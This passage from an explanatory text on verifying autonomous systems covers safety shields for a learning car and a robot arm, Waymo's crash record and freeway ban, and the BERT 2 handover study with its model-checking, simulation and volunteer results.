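Changing the network's outputs takes more work. If a new version had a fourth output for gentle braking, the engineers would have to redo the proof that links outputs to accelerations. KeYmaera X ran the original proof in about seven seconds, although people took longer to write it. A network that learns behind a shield may never learn to brake in time by itself, so removing the shield later could be dangerous.

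The theorem doesn't guarantee safety if the car itself changes. Suppose worn brakes reduce b from 6 to 5 m/s² and nobody updates the monitor. When the car is travelling at 30 metres per second and the lorry is 96 metres away, the monitor allows the car to accelerate. The car starts to brake half a second later and hits the lorry at about 45 km/h. With b set to 5, the monitor would have required a gap of 111 metres before allowing the car to accelerate.

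### Sensors, fallbacks and caution

The monitor relies on the sensors to locate the other vehicle. Engineers can allow for small errors. If the measured distance can be wrong by 2 metres and the speed by 1 metre per second, they can assume the worst of both and require a distance of 103 metres instead of 95. But if the camera misses the lorry altogether, as the racing car's scanner missed shiny walls, the monitor has no obstacle to check against and allows the car to accelerate.

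There also has to be a safe fallback. Braking works when the other car is ahead, and accelerating works when it is behind. The theorem covers only one other car at a time, so it doesn't resolve the case of a car with a lorry close in front and another close behind, where each fallback makes one of the two collisions more likely. Another case is a car that cuts in from the next lane, which the single-lane model leaves out. If it pulls in 10 metres ahead and brakes hard, a crash may already be unavoidable, and the theorem promises nothing from such a state. (The case of the robot arm deals with online checks around people, who can also step in suddenly.)

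How much the shield's caution lowers performance depends on how it responds. In ordinary traffic, a shield that always responded by braking lowered the score by 5%, while one that chose the best safe action didn't lower it at all. Pessimistic assumptions can reduce performance more. An engineer who wants the guarantee to hold on a wet road might set b to 3 m/s². The car would then need 175 metres to the lorry before it could accelerate, even on a dry day.

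### What 271 million miles show

The public evidence about driverless cars already on the road is mostly statistical. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. They were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Crashes with serious injuries or deaths were 95% less frequent.

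An independent study found a smaller but still large difference. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024 and counts only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The results varied by city, from 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

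These figures reflect the effects of everything the motorway theorem leaves out, such as dirty sensors, worn brakes and drivers who cut in. They also show how the cars compare with human drivers, which no theorem about stopping distances can do. But fatal crashes are so rare that comparing their rates requires enormous distances. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a company would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash, or about 470 million with one, to show with 95% confidence that its driverless cars did better. Waymo says it hasn't yet driven far enough to draw conclusions about deaths.

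Retraining is a problem for crash statistics too, because Waymo's total combines many software releases. If a new release has driven 5 million miles, we would expect about three injury crashes at the average rate, so even six could be due to chance. Waymo therefore uses a safety case, a type of assurance case, to approve new software, and treats the crash statistics as a check afterwards. But a theorem about safe actions applies to a new release from the first mile, as long as the theorem's assumptions hold.

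### Cones on the freeway

Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers only ordinary streets, because its cars have driven too few miles on freeways. In November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure on Route 101 on 5 November. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May over construction zones, and in June it told federal regulators about more than a dozen earlier incursions.

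*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo responded that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit on Route 101. They can both be right, because an incursion without a collision may put road workers in danger but doesn't appear in any crash statistic. Waymo also stopped its driverless freeway rides outside California, in Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

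A shield that enforced only the motorway theorem would not have prevented the incursions either, since a car can enter a closure without coming too close to the car ahead. An engineer could extend the specification by treating the first cone as a stationary obstacle. The shield could then use the formula for the lorry to keep the car out of the closure, provided the car, travelling at 30 metres per second, recognised the closure from at least 95 metres away. Recognising closures is harder, because they differ in their cones, signs and parked lorries, and a formula for "closed lane" is difficult to write for the same reason as one for pictures of a taxiway. Before the DMV reopens the freeways to Waymo, it wants the company to show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

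## A robot that hands over a table leg

A robot that hands something to a person needs that person's cooperation, whereas the motorway car only has to keep its distance from other drivers. The handover works only if the person takes hold of the object at the right moment. In *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, Webster, Western and colleagues (2016) examined such a handover with a model checker, a simulator and ten volunteers, and at first got a different result from each.

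Their robot, BERT 2, is a humanoid upper body at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory that helps a person assemble a table. When the person gives a signal, the robot picks up a table leg, holds it out and announces that it is ready. The person replies that they are ready too, looks at the leg and pulls gently. BERT 2 then checks three things:

- Gaze: do motion-tracking cameras show the person's head turned towards the leg?
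- Pressure: have the robot's fingers shifted, which suggests that the person is taking the weight?
- Location: do the cameras show the person's hand on the leg?

The robot lets go only if all three readings are "ready". Otherwise it keeps hold of the leg and ends the handover. The researchers set a target of 95% successful handovers for a factory and 60% for a research laboratory.

### A perfect person and three guesses

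They built the formal model in PRISM, the probabilistic model checker used in the taxiway case. The model has about 300 lines of code in nine modules. Four describe the person (their decisions, gaze, grip and hand position), four describe the robot and its three sensors, and one keeps time.

The person in the model can get distracted, but the researchers set the probability of this to zero. They also assumed that the person always looks, pulls and places their hand correctly. They wanted to study typical use by someone who knows the robot and wants the handover to succeed. They had no data for the sensors, so they guessed that each reading is right 95% of the time.

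PRISM calculated a success rate of 99.9995%. The rate is high because the modelled robot keeps reading its sensors until all three report "ready" or 100 seconds have passed. All three are right at once 0.95³ ≈ 86% of the time. If the readings are independent, five attempts in a row fail about 6 times in 100,000.

### Three different success rates

The simulator ran the robot's real control code in a simulated physical world. Only 80 of 100 handovers succeeded, mainly because the leg slipped out of the robot's hand, a failure missing from the formal model. The researchers noticed the problem by watching early simulations. Their automatic check started only after the sensors had reported "ready", so it would have missed a leg that fell before then.

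They then had the real robot pick up and carry the object 100 times, and the object slipped three times. The simulated grip was too weak.

Finally, ten volunteers took part, eight of whom worked or studied in robotics. Each practised until they had completed three handovers in a row, then did ten more that counted. They completed 88 out of 100:

| Method | Success rate | Causes of failure |
|---|---|---|
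| Model checking | 99.9995% | The robot runs out of time |
| Simulation | 80% | Mainly the leg slipping |
| Volunteers | 88% | Pressure sensor missed a gentle pull (7), cameras lost track of the leg (3), leg slipped (2) |

With only 100 runs each, the difference between 80% and 88% could be due to chance. But the simulated and real robots failed for mostly different reasons. The table leg slipped far too often in the simulation, and the simulated sensors never made the mistakes that caused ten of the twelve real failures. An engineer who compared only the totals might have accepted the simulator as it was.

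### Tuning until the numbers agree

The researchers then adjusted the simulator to match the volunteers' results. They gave the table leg and the robot's joints more realistic physical properties and made the cameras lose track of the leg in 3.1% of readings. By trial and error, they also lowered the weakest simulated pull from 5 newtons to 1, at which point the pressure sensor failed about as often as it had with the volunteers. The simulated robot then completed 439 of 500 handovers, or 87.8%. In one run the control software crashed because it couldn't connect to the motion planner in time, a failure that had not occurred with the volunteers.

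Putting the measured sensor errors into the PRISM model hardly changed the success rate, which stayed at 99.9995%. The pressure sensor had failed in 7.1% of handovers, but the model applied this rate to each reading and then let the robot try again. When the researchers allowed only one reading per sensor, the success rate fell to 90.0%. Adding the slips lowered it to 88.2%, and adding the software crash lowered it to 88.0%.

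Webster and colleagues summarise the three results as 87.9% ± 0.1%. They acknowledge that the experiments alone would have given a similar figure, but argue that the agreement justifies more confidence in it. The formal result adds little, however, because it is simply the product of four success rates:

(91/98) × (95/98) × 0.98 × 0.998 ≈ 0.880

These are the rates at which the pressure sensor works, the location sensor works, the grip holds and the software doesn't crash. The first three come from the volunteers' trials. If we split the failures in those trials by cause and multiply the success rates together, we are almost bound to get the overall success rate we started with. The result could have differed noticeably only if the failures had often coincided or the model had left out a common one.

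The "± 0.1%" is also misleading because it measures how close the three numbers are to one another. A result of 88 out of 100 is compatible with any true success rate from about 80% to 93%.

Other descriptions of this kind of work have the same weakness. *Modeling and Simulation Based Engineering in the Context of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) gives the example of a robot arm and a worker assembling parts together. If the model and the experiment disagree, engineers revise the model of the worker, the interaction rules or the time limits until these stop changing. But a model may stop changing only because nobody has tried it on anything new.

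To confirm the model independently, the researchers would have to predict a result before measuring it. Their published scores allow a small test of this kind. The first five volunteers completed 43 of 50 handovers, so a model tuned to them alone would have predicted a success rate of 86%. The other five completed 45 of 50, or 90%, which is close enough to suggest that the model would work for more people with the same training in the same laboratory. A heavier object or people with no practice would be a harder test, and Webster and colleagues warn that failure rates measured under one set of conditions may not hold under others.

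The disagreements were more useful than the final agreement because they exposed the missing slips and the mistake about repeated readings. The extra simulations revealed the software crash. If the real robot's software also crashed once in 500 handovers, 100 trials would have an 82% chance of including no crash.

### Does the robot ever let go too soon?

Webster and colleagues also checked seven other requirements, but did not try to make the methods agree on them:

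| Requirement | Model checking | Simulation | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the person isn't ready, the robot doesn't hand over the leg | 100% | 53 of 53 | Never arose |
| If the person is ready, it does | 88.0% | 446 of 446 | 88 of 98 |
| It decides within a time limit | 100% | 499 of 500 | 93 of 93 |
| It always releases, refuses or times out | 99.8% | 499 of 500 | 93 of 93 |
| It doesn't close its hand when the person is too close | Not modelled | 500 of 500 | 25 of 25 |
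| It starts at restricted speed | Not modelled | 437 of 500 | 78 of 98 |
| Within 10 cm of the person, its hand moves slower than 250 mm/s | Not modelled | Never arose | 90 of 90 |

The results for the requirement in the first row, which protects people's feet, look perfect, but they give us almost no evidence about what BERT 2 does when someone looks away. In the formal model, the person is always ready by the time the robot checks, so the proof doesn't cover the situation that the requirement is about. The volunteers were always ready too. In the simulation, the automatic check counted the person as ready whenever the sensors reported "ready", so it could not have caught a sensor that was wrong.

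The researchers' first guess at the sensors' accuracy suggests that this could be a real problem. Suppose someone has their hand on the leg and is pulling, but is looking at a colleague. If the gaze sensor wrongly reports "ready" 5% of the time, all three sensors report "ready" in 0.05 × 0.95² ≈ 4.5% of attempts. Over ten independent attempts, the robot has a 37% chance of letting go. Repeated readings make a successful handover almost certain, but they also make a premature release much more likely. The revised model doesn't have this problem, because it assumes that the sensors never wrongly report "ready". The researchers assumed this because they had seen no such errors, but the volunteers had never behaved in a way that could have produced one.

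PRISM could probably have handled a model of a less attentive person. The final model had only 15,623 states, and PRISM checked each property in less than a minute, whereas the 500 simulations took nearly ten hours.

Testing revealed the clearest safety violation. BERT 2 moved too fast when it returned to its starting position in 63 of the 500 simulations and 20 of 98 trials with volunteers. (For the volunteer trials, the study's text gives 78 violations, but its results list 78 passes.) The researchers recommended a speed limit for this movement. PRISM could not have found the problem because the formal model doesn't include speeds.

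### Writing down good behaviour

Kress-Gazit and colleagues write that formal methods are difficult to apply when robots work with people because good interaction is hard to specify, people adapt to the robot, and there is no typical person.

Even a simple word can be hard to specify. For BERT 2, "ready" had one meaning for the researchers watching the volunteers and another in the simulator's automatic check. Kress-Gazit and colleagues add that people must be able to see that a robot is safe, which may require larger safety margins. They also point out that some failures matter more than others. Standing too close to someone may be a minor mistake, but dropping an object that the robot and the person are both holding can affect how they work together for a long time.

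Some social rules are easy to write in temporal logic. Porfirio, Sauppé and colleagues (2018), in *Authoring and Verifying Human-Robot Interactions*, built a tool called RoVer in which a designer assembles a robot's behaviour from blocks such as "greet", "ask" and "hand over". PRISM runs in the background and reports any rule that the design breaks. The rule against interrupting people is

□(human_speaking → ¬robot_speaking)

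The published formula leaves out the brackets, which weakens it in the same way as the meeting-room rule in the office example.

In one RoVer example, a robot greets someone, checks their name and gives them a parcel. RoVer finds that the robot might leave without saying goodbye if it can't confirm the name, and that it might keep greeting someone who is busy. The designer can fix the repeated greetings by making the robot wait silently after the first one.

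Porfirio and colleagues tested RoVer with nine students, five of whom received its feedback. These five judged more accurately how many errors their designs contained and found the errors easier to understand. But they weren't clearly faster, and their final designs weren't clearly better. With so few students, the study could only have detected large differences.

RoVer also raises false alarms because it treats unlikely events the same as likely ones. A deeper problem is that the right rule depends on where the robot works. Porfirio and colleagues cite a study of a hospital delivery robot whose attempts to get attention seemed friendly to staff in one unit but disruptive in another, where people were harder to interrupt. A temporal logic formula can forbid interruptions in a particular place, but someone first has to find out whether people there mind them.

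In *Plenty to FRET About*, Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) formalised the safety requirements for a robot that helps people get dressed. They started with 146 requirements in ordinary English and used FRET, a NASA tool that translates structured English into temporal logic. Many requirements described the same behaviour and others had to be split, which left 117 different formal requirements. The work took ten weeks, including about ten hours of discussion with an expert on the robot.

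The expert also had to put numbers on vague words, based on experience from laboratory experiments. "Timely" became 30 seconds in one requirement and five time steps in another. The robot was supposed to detect possible collisions with the user "with a high level of accuracy", which became a probability of at least 0.9. A robot that misses one possible collision in ten would satisfy this. Over ten such situations, it would have a 65% chance of missing at least one. The number may be far too low, but a doctor or a patient can now see it and object, which they couldn't do when the requirement only said "a high level of accuracy".

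### People who get tired or used to the robot

Adaptation happens over very different periods. Kress-Gazit and colleagues mention that people tire between morning and evening, and that their abilities improve or decline over months. People may also show less emotion as they get used to a robot, which makes their reactions harder for the robot to detect. The robot may adapt too, so each keeps changing in response to the other.

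The BERT 2 study measured very little of this. The volunteers learned the task in practice runs that didn't count, and the researchers found no trend over the ten handovers that followed. A worker who takes 200 table legs a day might learn to pull harder, which would prevent the most common failure, but might also stop looking at the leg.

Tiredness is easier to model. *Statistical Model Checking of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Lestingi, Askarpour and colleagues, 2020) models a robot that leads a hospital patient along a corridor. It uses statistical model checking, which runs a model many times with random choices and estimates a probability from the results. This avoids state explosion but covers only a sample of the possible runs.

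In a more developed version of the model, which Lestingi, Askarpour and colleagues describe in *Formal Verification of Human-Robot Interaction in Healthcare Scenarios*, fatigue F ranges from 0 (fully rested) to 1 (exhausted):

F(t) = 1 − (1 − F₀)e^(−λt) while walking

F(t) = F₀e^(−μt) while resting

Here F₀ is the fatigue at the start of the walk or rest, and λ and μ determine how fast the person tires and recovers. If both are 0.005 per second, as in the first study, a rested patient reaches 78% fatigue after five minutes of walking, and five minutes of rest brings this down to 17%. In that study the robot started and stopped at random. The probability that the patient collapsed while the robot was moving was negligible for the first five minutes but exceeded 90% after two hours. Lestingi and colleagues concluded that the robot should monitor the patient's fatigue and stop when necessary.

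The later model also includes "free will", a random choice by the person to start or stop walking. This is more realistic than BERT 2's perfectly obedient partner, but the modelled person still doesn't adapt to the robot. The model keeps no memory of how the robot has behaved, so a patient it has twice left standing in the corridor is as likely to follow it as before.

People can also do things that the random choices don't cover. In *A Deployment Framework for Formally Verified Human-Robot Interactions* (Lestingi, Askarpour and colleagues, 2021), a robot with a 30% charged battery had to guide one person and then follow a doctor. Statistical model checking estimated at least a 90% chance that it would finish within 70 seconds. When a real user controlled the people in a simulator, 96% of the runs finished in time. The researchers then made the doctor start about four and a half minutes late,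 and the robot ran out of battery before finishing.

They responded by starting the robot with a 90% charge, which allows for a late doctor without predicting how late the doctor will be. The group has since added a step that learns a new model of the person from recorded runs. This step could track gradual changes, but only once they start to appear in the recordings.

### From six out of ten to ten out of ten

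BERT 2's success rate averaged 88% but varied between volunteers. Four completed all ten handovers, while one, a postdoctoral roboticist, completed only six. Neither of the two people without robotics experience did as badly. Even so, if every handover had the same 88% chance of success, there would be about a one in five chance that at least one of ten volunteers scored six or less. Ten handovers per person are too few to tell whether the low score reflects a real difference between people or bad luck.

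Differences in physical ability can be much larger. In the 2021 model, a healthy young person can walk for about two and a half hours before becoming exhausted, a healthy elderly person for less than ten minutes, and a sick young person for less than eight. An engineer chooses one of these profiles for each person. In *Specification, Stochastic Modeling and Analysis of Interactive Service Robotic Applications*, Lestingi, Zerla and colleagues also draw the fatigue parameters from a probability distribution for people of similar age and health, to allow for differences within a group.

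*How to Formally Model Human in Collaborative Robotics* (2020) recommends probabilistic models that include human errors, but says they need huge data sets on, for example, how fast people move during a task and how often they interrupt the robot. It adds that modelling every possible error may not be feasible and suggests concentrating on the most frequent ones. Modelling those would improve an estimate of the success rate, but a rare error could still injure someone.

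For some requirements, one simple model may be enough for everybody. Kress-Gazit and colleagues cite driver-assistance systems that suggest a break when the driver stares or their eyes stop moving, which are signs of sleepiness in anyone. BERT 2's gaze check is similar, since it makes sense for the robot to hold on to a table leg when the person isn't looking at it, whoever they are.

Engineers can also avoid predicting people by treating them as adversaries. The survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) distinguishes this approach from methods that treat the person as a collaborator or as someone with uncertain behaviour, but it still lists human adaptation and variability among areas for future work. Treating the person as an adversary covers everyone from the expert to the distracted beginner, and it would have been the right choice for the rule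 that BERT 2 mustn't let go too soon. But it can't show that handovers usually succeed, because an adversary would never take the leg. For the robot arm in the next case, the main requirement is to avoid hurting anyone, so engineers can rely on worst-case limits on how fast people move.

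## A robot arm that works beside a person

To keep a robot arm from hurting the person beside it, Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich assumes a top speed for the human body and computes all the space a person could occupy in the next few tenths of a second. The arm may move only if it can stop before anyone could reach it. This is reachability analysis again, but the robot repeats it continuously while it works.

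Suppose a sensor has located someone's hand, and no part of the body moves faster than 1.6 metres per second. Within 0.5 seconds the hand can travel at most 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 metres, so it must be inside a sphere with a radius of 0.8 metres. If the sensor can be wrong by 3 centimetres and its readings are 0.05 seconds old, the radius grows to 0.8 + 0.03 + 0.08 = 0.91 metres. The sphere covers both a reach for a screwdriver and a sudden wave to a colleague, so the robot doesn't need to estimate which is more likely.

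### One control cycle

Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, put such a check around an arm controlled by a neural network. Five times a second, the network picks a new target for the arm's six joints. The check, a shield like the motorway car's, runs 250 times a second:

1. It reads the measured positions of the person's joints.
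2. It plans the arm's next short movement towards the target, followed by a complete stop.
3. It computes the space each part of the body could occupy until the arm has stopped, and the space the arm would sweep through.
4. If the two don't overlap, the arm makes the movement and the program stores the new stop. Otherwise the arm carries out the stop stored earlier.

The program encloses the person and the arm in capsules, which are cylinders with rounded ends, because a computer can test these for overlap quickly. A check takes half a millisecond on average.

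Suppose the arm's path passes 55 centimetres from a hand, and the next movement and stop would together take 0.3 seconds. At 1.6 metres per second the hand could cover 48 centimetres in that time, or 51 with a measurement error of 3 centimetres, so the arm can go ahead. As the arm speeds up, it needs longer to stop. Once the movement and stop would take 0.33 seconds, the hand could cover 56 centimetres, including the error, and the arm brakes even if the hand hasn't moved.

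Hard braking lets the arm work closer to people. Thumm and Althoff limited acceleration in ordinary movements to spare the joints, but used the manufacturer's physical limits for emergency stops. From the top joint speed, an emergency stop takes about 0.23 seconds, while a stop within the ordinary limits would take more than 1.1 seconds. They assumed a human speed of 2 metres per second, at which a hand could travel 0.45 metres during the emergency stop and 2.3 metres during the slower one.

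### Why a safe stop is always ready

As with the motorway car, an induction argument extends the guarantee from one short check to any length of time. The arm starts at rest, which counts as safe. Suppose that at some moment it has a verified stop available. If the next movement passes the check, the arm makes it and has a new verified stop at the end. If the movement fails the check, the arm carries out the old stop, which is still safe because the program verified it against everything the person could do until the arm came to rest. Either way, the arm has a verified stop available or is at rest, so the same argument applies to the next cycle.

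This argument depends on the top speed, the sensor's error bound and the arm's ability to follow its planned path but, like the motorway theorem, not on the network.

In this guarantee, "safe" also means only that the arm will have stopped before anyone touches it. A person can still get hurt by walking into the stationary arm.

### Learning next to a simulated person

Thumm and Althoff trained the network by reinforcement learning, with and without the check. The simulated person replayed a motion-capture recording of someone walking to a table and using a wrench, with the position and starting time varied. The arm had to reach random goals in one experiment, and in the other the person stood in the way of the shortest path.

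| | Random goals | Person in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous collisions without the check | About 20% of episodes | Almost every episode at first, later about 25% |
| Dangerous collisions with the check | None | None |
| Reaching the goal without the check | About 65% | The network didn't learn to do it |
| Reaching the goal with the check | About 65% | The network learned to go round the person |

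The check helped learning in the second experiment because a collision ended the episode, and without the check the network rarely got far enough to find a way round. When goals were random, the check slowed learning slightly, but the network ended up just as successful as without it. With the check, about 10% of the random-goal episodes ended when the simulated person walked into the stopped arm. In another 25%, the arm ran out of time, mostly because the person blocked the way to the goal.

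The theorem predicts the observed absence of dangerous collisions, so the experiment mainly tests whether the software implements the theorem correctly. The study used no physical robot, and a recorded person can't be startled by the arm or lean in to see what it is doing.

### The distances in the standards

The assumed speeds come from ISO 13855, an international standard for how far safeguards must be from dangerous machinery. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the basic formula in the current edition, which dates from November 2024:

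S = K × T + D + Z

Here S is the required distance, K is the speed of approach and T is the time until the machine has stopped. D allows for someone reaching past the safeguard, and Z for factors such as measurement error and weakening brakes. K is 2,000 millimetres per second for hands and arms and 1,600 for walking. The higher speed applies unless it gives a distance of more than 500 millimetres, in which case the standard allows the lower one. With T = 0.5 seconds, the higher speed gives 1,000 millimetres, so the lower speed can be used, which gives 800 millimetres before D and Z are added.

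If the machine itself moves, the distance must also include how far it travels before it stops. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024) added a calculation for mobile machines that people might approach from an unknown direction.

ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025 and now includes ISO/TS 15066, the earlier specification for robots that share a workspace with people. According to IBF Solutions, the standard covers three kinds of collaboration. A person can guide the robot by hand, the robot can keep its distance from people (speed and separation monitoring), or the robot can limit the force of any contact (power and force limiting).

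Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, give a standard rule for the second kind, in the form of a maximum speed for the robot. Rearranged to give the required distance, it becomes

S = vₕ(Tᵣ + v/a) + vTᵣ + v²/(2a) + C

The person approaches at speed vₕ throughout the robot's reaction time Tᵣ and its braking time v/a. The next two terms are the distance the robot covers while reacting and braking, and C is a safety margin. With the values Parma and colleagues used (vₕ = 1.6 m/s, Tᵣ = 0.15 s, a = 2.5 m/s² and C = 0.25 m), the distances are:

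| Arm's speed towards the person | Person could cover | Arm covers | Required distance, with margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.56 m | 0.13 m | 0.94 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.88 m | 0.35 m | 1.48 m |
| 2 m/s | 1.52 m | 1.10 m | 2.87 m |

More than half of each distance allows for movement that the person probably won't make. Software can also monitor a separation rule without enforcing it. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a simulated warehouse in which a runtime monitor checked the distance between an overhead robot and a worker. Such a monitor can report that the robot is too close, but the arm must still be able to stop in time.

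### Forty-one laps instead of 789

Parma and colleagues measured how much this caution slows the arm. They simulated an arm that moved objects back and forth for 15,000 seconds near a person whose movements they had recorded. Under the standard rule, the arm averaged 15% of its intended speed and completed 41 laps. With a controller that used the person's measured acceleration to predict the smallest gap between person and arm during braking, it averaged 81% and completed 789 laps. However, it reached only 93% of the points on its route because it sometimes swerved.

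The faster controller no longer covers everything the person could do. It assumes that their acceleration stays constant while the arm brakes, and uses the 25-centimetre margin to allow for the error. In a test with a live person, the predicted gap sometimes fell below this margin while the arm was still moving towards them. The arm was braking or starting to retreat, but it couldn't reverse fast enough. Parma and colleagues suggest a larger margin for such cases, which would lose some of the gain in speed.

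Better measurement can reduce the number of stops without weakening the worst case. A system that knows only that someone has entered a zone must assume that they could be anywhere in it, whereas one that tracks each joint can let the arm keep moving on the far side of the table. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, compared these approaches. They recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, and simulated how far an arm would get along its route beside them:

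| Rule for the arm | Progress compared with an unrestricted arm |
|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of its base | 6.8% |
| Always stay below 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
| Stop before any possible contact, using tracked joints | 59.2% |
| Allow contact, using the limits for a trapped body part | 82.3% |
| Allow contact, using separate limits for trapped and free body parts | 92.6% |

Tracking the joints made the arm almost nine times as productive as it was with the fixed zone. The last two rows are for the group's newer method, SARA shield, which permits some contact.

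### How hard the arm may touch someone

An earlier version of the shield, described in *Human-Robot Gym* (2023), allowed contact only after slowing the arm to 5 millimetres per second. SARA shield instead limits the arm's kinetic energy, depending on which part of the body it could hit, how sharp the arm or tool is, and whether the person could get trapped. These are some of the limits, in joules:

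| Body part | Blunt surface | Sharp edge, person free to move | Sharp edge, person trapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 0.49 | 0.375 | 0.02 |
| Chest | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Face | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

In one of the team's tests, the arm struck with an effective mass of about 4.3 kilograms. Under limits on kinetic energy (½mv²), an arm like this could touch a hand with a blunt surface at 0.48 metres per second, but it would have to slow to 0.10 metres per second with a sharp edge that might trap the hand against the table.

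The final draft of ISO 10218-2 also offered a simpler mode that treated any contact below 0.25 metres per second as safe. At that speed the same arm has 0.13 joules of kinetic energy, which is more than the limit for a face and over six times the limit for a hand trapped by a sharp edge. Thumm and colleagues therefore argue that this mode doesn't guarantee safety for every robot.

To decide which limit applies, the program checks whether anyone could get trapped. It rules this out if the gap between the arm and the table is wider than the body part, or if every point on that part of the arm is moving away from the table. Otherwise, it uses the lower limit. It applies similar tests to gaps between two parts of the arm, and combines body parts that could get trapped together, such as two hands.

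The team tested the limits on a physical arm, with a force-measuring device in place of a person. No impact exceeded the permitted force. When people worked beside the arm, it made 94% of the progress it would have made without restrictions, compared with 56% under the rule that prevents all contact.

But the method assumes that a hand can move towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second only when it computes where the hand could be. When it computes the impact, it assumes that the person doesn't make the collision worse by moving into the arm. If the arm moves at 0.4 metres per second and a hand moves towards it at 1.6, they meet at 2 metres per second, and the impact has 25 times the energy it would have if the hand were still, given the same effective masses. Most methods that permit contact make the same assumption about the impact, but it means that the guarantee doesn't cover every movement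 inside the computed space.

The limits also depend on what the robot is holding. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) points out that tools and sharp objects can reduce the contact area, which lowers the safe force. If the arm picks up a knife but the software is still set for a blunt gripper, the check will use the wrong limit.

*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) used SARA's limits to assess a learning robot in a factory. When someone came near, the robot slowed to 70% of its normal speed, which kept it within the limits for hands, arms and chests. It would have had to slow to about 43% to meet the limit for heads. The analysis excluded heads because the robot worked below 1.2 metres, where contact with a head seemed unlikely, although a worker's head could be that low if they bent down to pick up a screw.

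### Predictions that become less certain

A robot can also make fewer unnecessary stops by predicting where the person is going, but it may remain confident in its prediction when the person does something unexpected. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018), Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues addressed this by having the robot predict a wider range of movements when the person stops fitting its model.

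Their robot was a small quadcopter flying near someone on foot. It assumed that the person was walking to a known goal and gave each possible next step u a probability proportional to

e^(βQ(u))

Q(u) is higher the more directly the step leads to the goal. β represents the robot's confidence in this model. The predictions form a narrow path to the goal when β is large and spread in every direction when it is close to zero. The robot updates its estimate of β each time it observes a step.

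As a simplified example, suppose the person can step straight ahead or sideways, and Q is lower by 1 for the sideways step. The probability of a sideways step is then about 0.005% if β is 10 and 49% if β is 0.05. If the robot initially considers both values of β equally likely, one sideways step lowers the probability of the high value from 50% to about 0.01%. A straight step would have raised it to 66%, so the robot can lose confidence in the high value much faster than it gains it.

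Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them beside a simulated quadcopter. In some walks, the person went around a coffee spill that wasn't in the robot's model. In those walks, the adaptive robot generally kept further from the person than robots with β fixed at 0.05 or 10, and also reached its goal sooner. When the person headed for a goal that wasn't in the model, the adaptive robot kept a similar distance from the person as the other robots did, but arrived several seconds earlier. The team also flew a real quadcopter around a person.

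The quadcopter's guarantee is weaker than the arm's. The planner rejects a position if the predicted probability of a collision there exceeds 1%, but it doesn't add up the risk along the path. If ten positions each carried an independent risk of 1%, the total risk would be 9.6%, but the planner would still treat it as 1%. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation is optimistic, but argue that frequent replanning makes up for this because the robot can change course as the risk rises.

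The quadcopter's predictions also spread out only after the person has done something unexpected. Someone who suddenly turns and moves at 1.6 metres per second covers 32 centimetres in the first 0.2 seconds. The Munich method already allows for that turn, but the quadcopter's predictions may have given it almost no probability.

### One dangerous failure in a million hours

Industrial certification requires far smaller probabilities. Collaborative robots commonly have to reach performance level d, which requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. If a robot passed someone 100 times an hour and each pass really carried a 1% risk of collision, it would average one collision an hour, a million times the limit.

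Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, tried to get below this limit with learned predictions from ordinary cameras. They used conformal prediction, explained in the taxiway case, to put a sphere around each predicted joint position. SARA shield then checked the arm's movements against these spheres. The predicted space had a median volume of 0.09 cubic metres, compared with 0.69 under the assumption that people could move at 2 metres per second in any direction.

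With the smaller space, at least one joint left its sphere in 1.3% of the predictions, compared with 0.3% for the larger space. A failed prediction is dangerous only if the arm is where it could hit the person, so the researchers replayed the failed predictions at 265 billion random positions around a simulated arm. Four of these replays led to a dangerous contact. From this they calculated, with 99.999% confidence, that there would be at most 0.95 dangerous failures per million hours, just under the limit.

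That number depends heavily on the test conditions. The simulated person was in the arm's path for only 2.3 minutes an hour. If the risk grows in proportion to that time, someone who works there continuously could face up to 25 dangerous failures per million hours. The test movements also came from a single person, and the researchers removed any faster than 2 metres per second. Replaying the same failures billions of times shows how often they would matter for this arm, but not how other people move. The team plans to use more varied data and acknowledges that certification would also require backup hardware, which its system lacks.

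### What the arm can't see or stop

If the sensors miss a person, the arm may run at full speed, just as the motorway car would accelerate towards an unseen lorry. The camera system treats an empty picture as unreliable input and briefly relies on its last predictions. But it assumes that exactly one person is present throughout, which is false if a second worker steps in behind the first.

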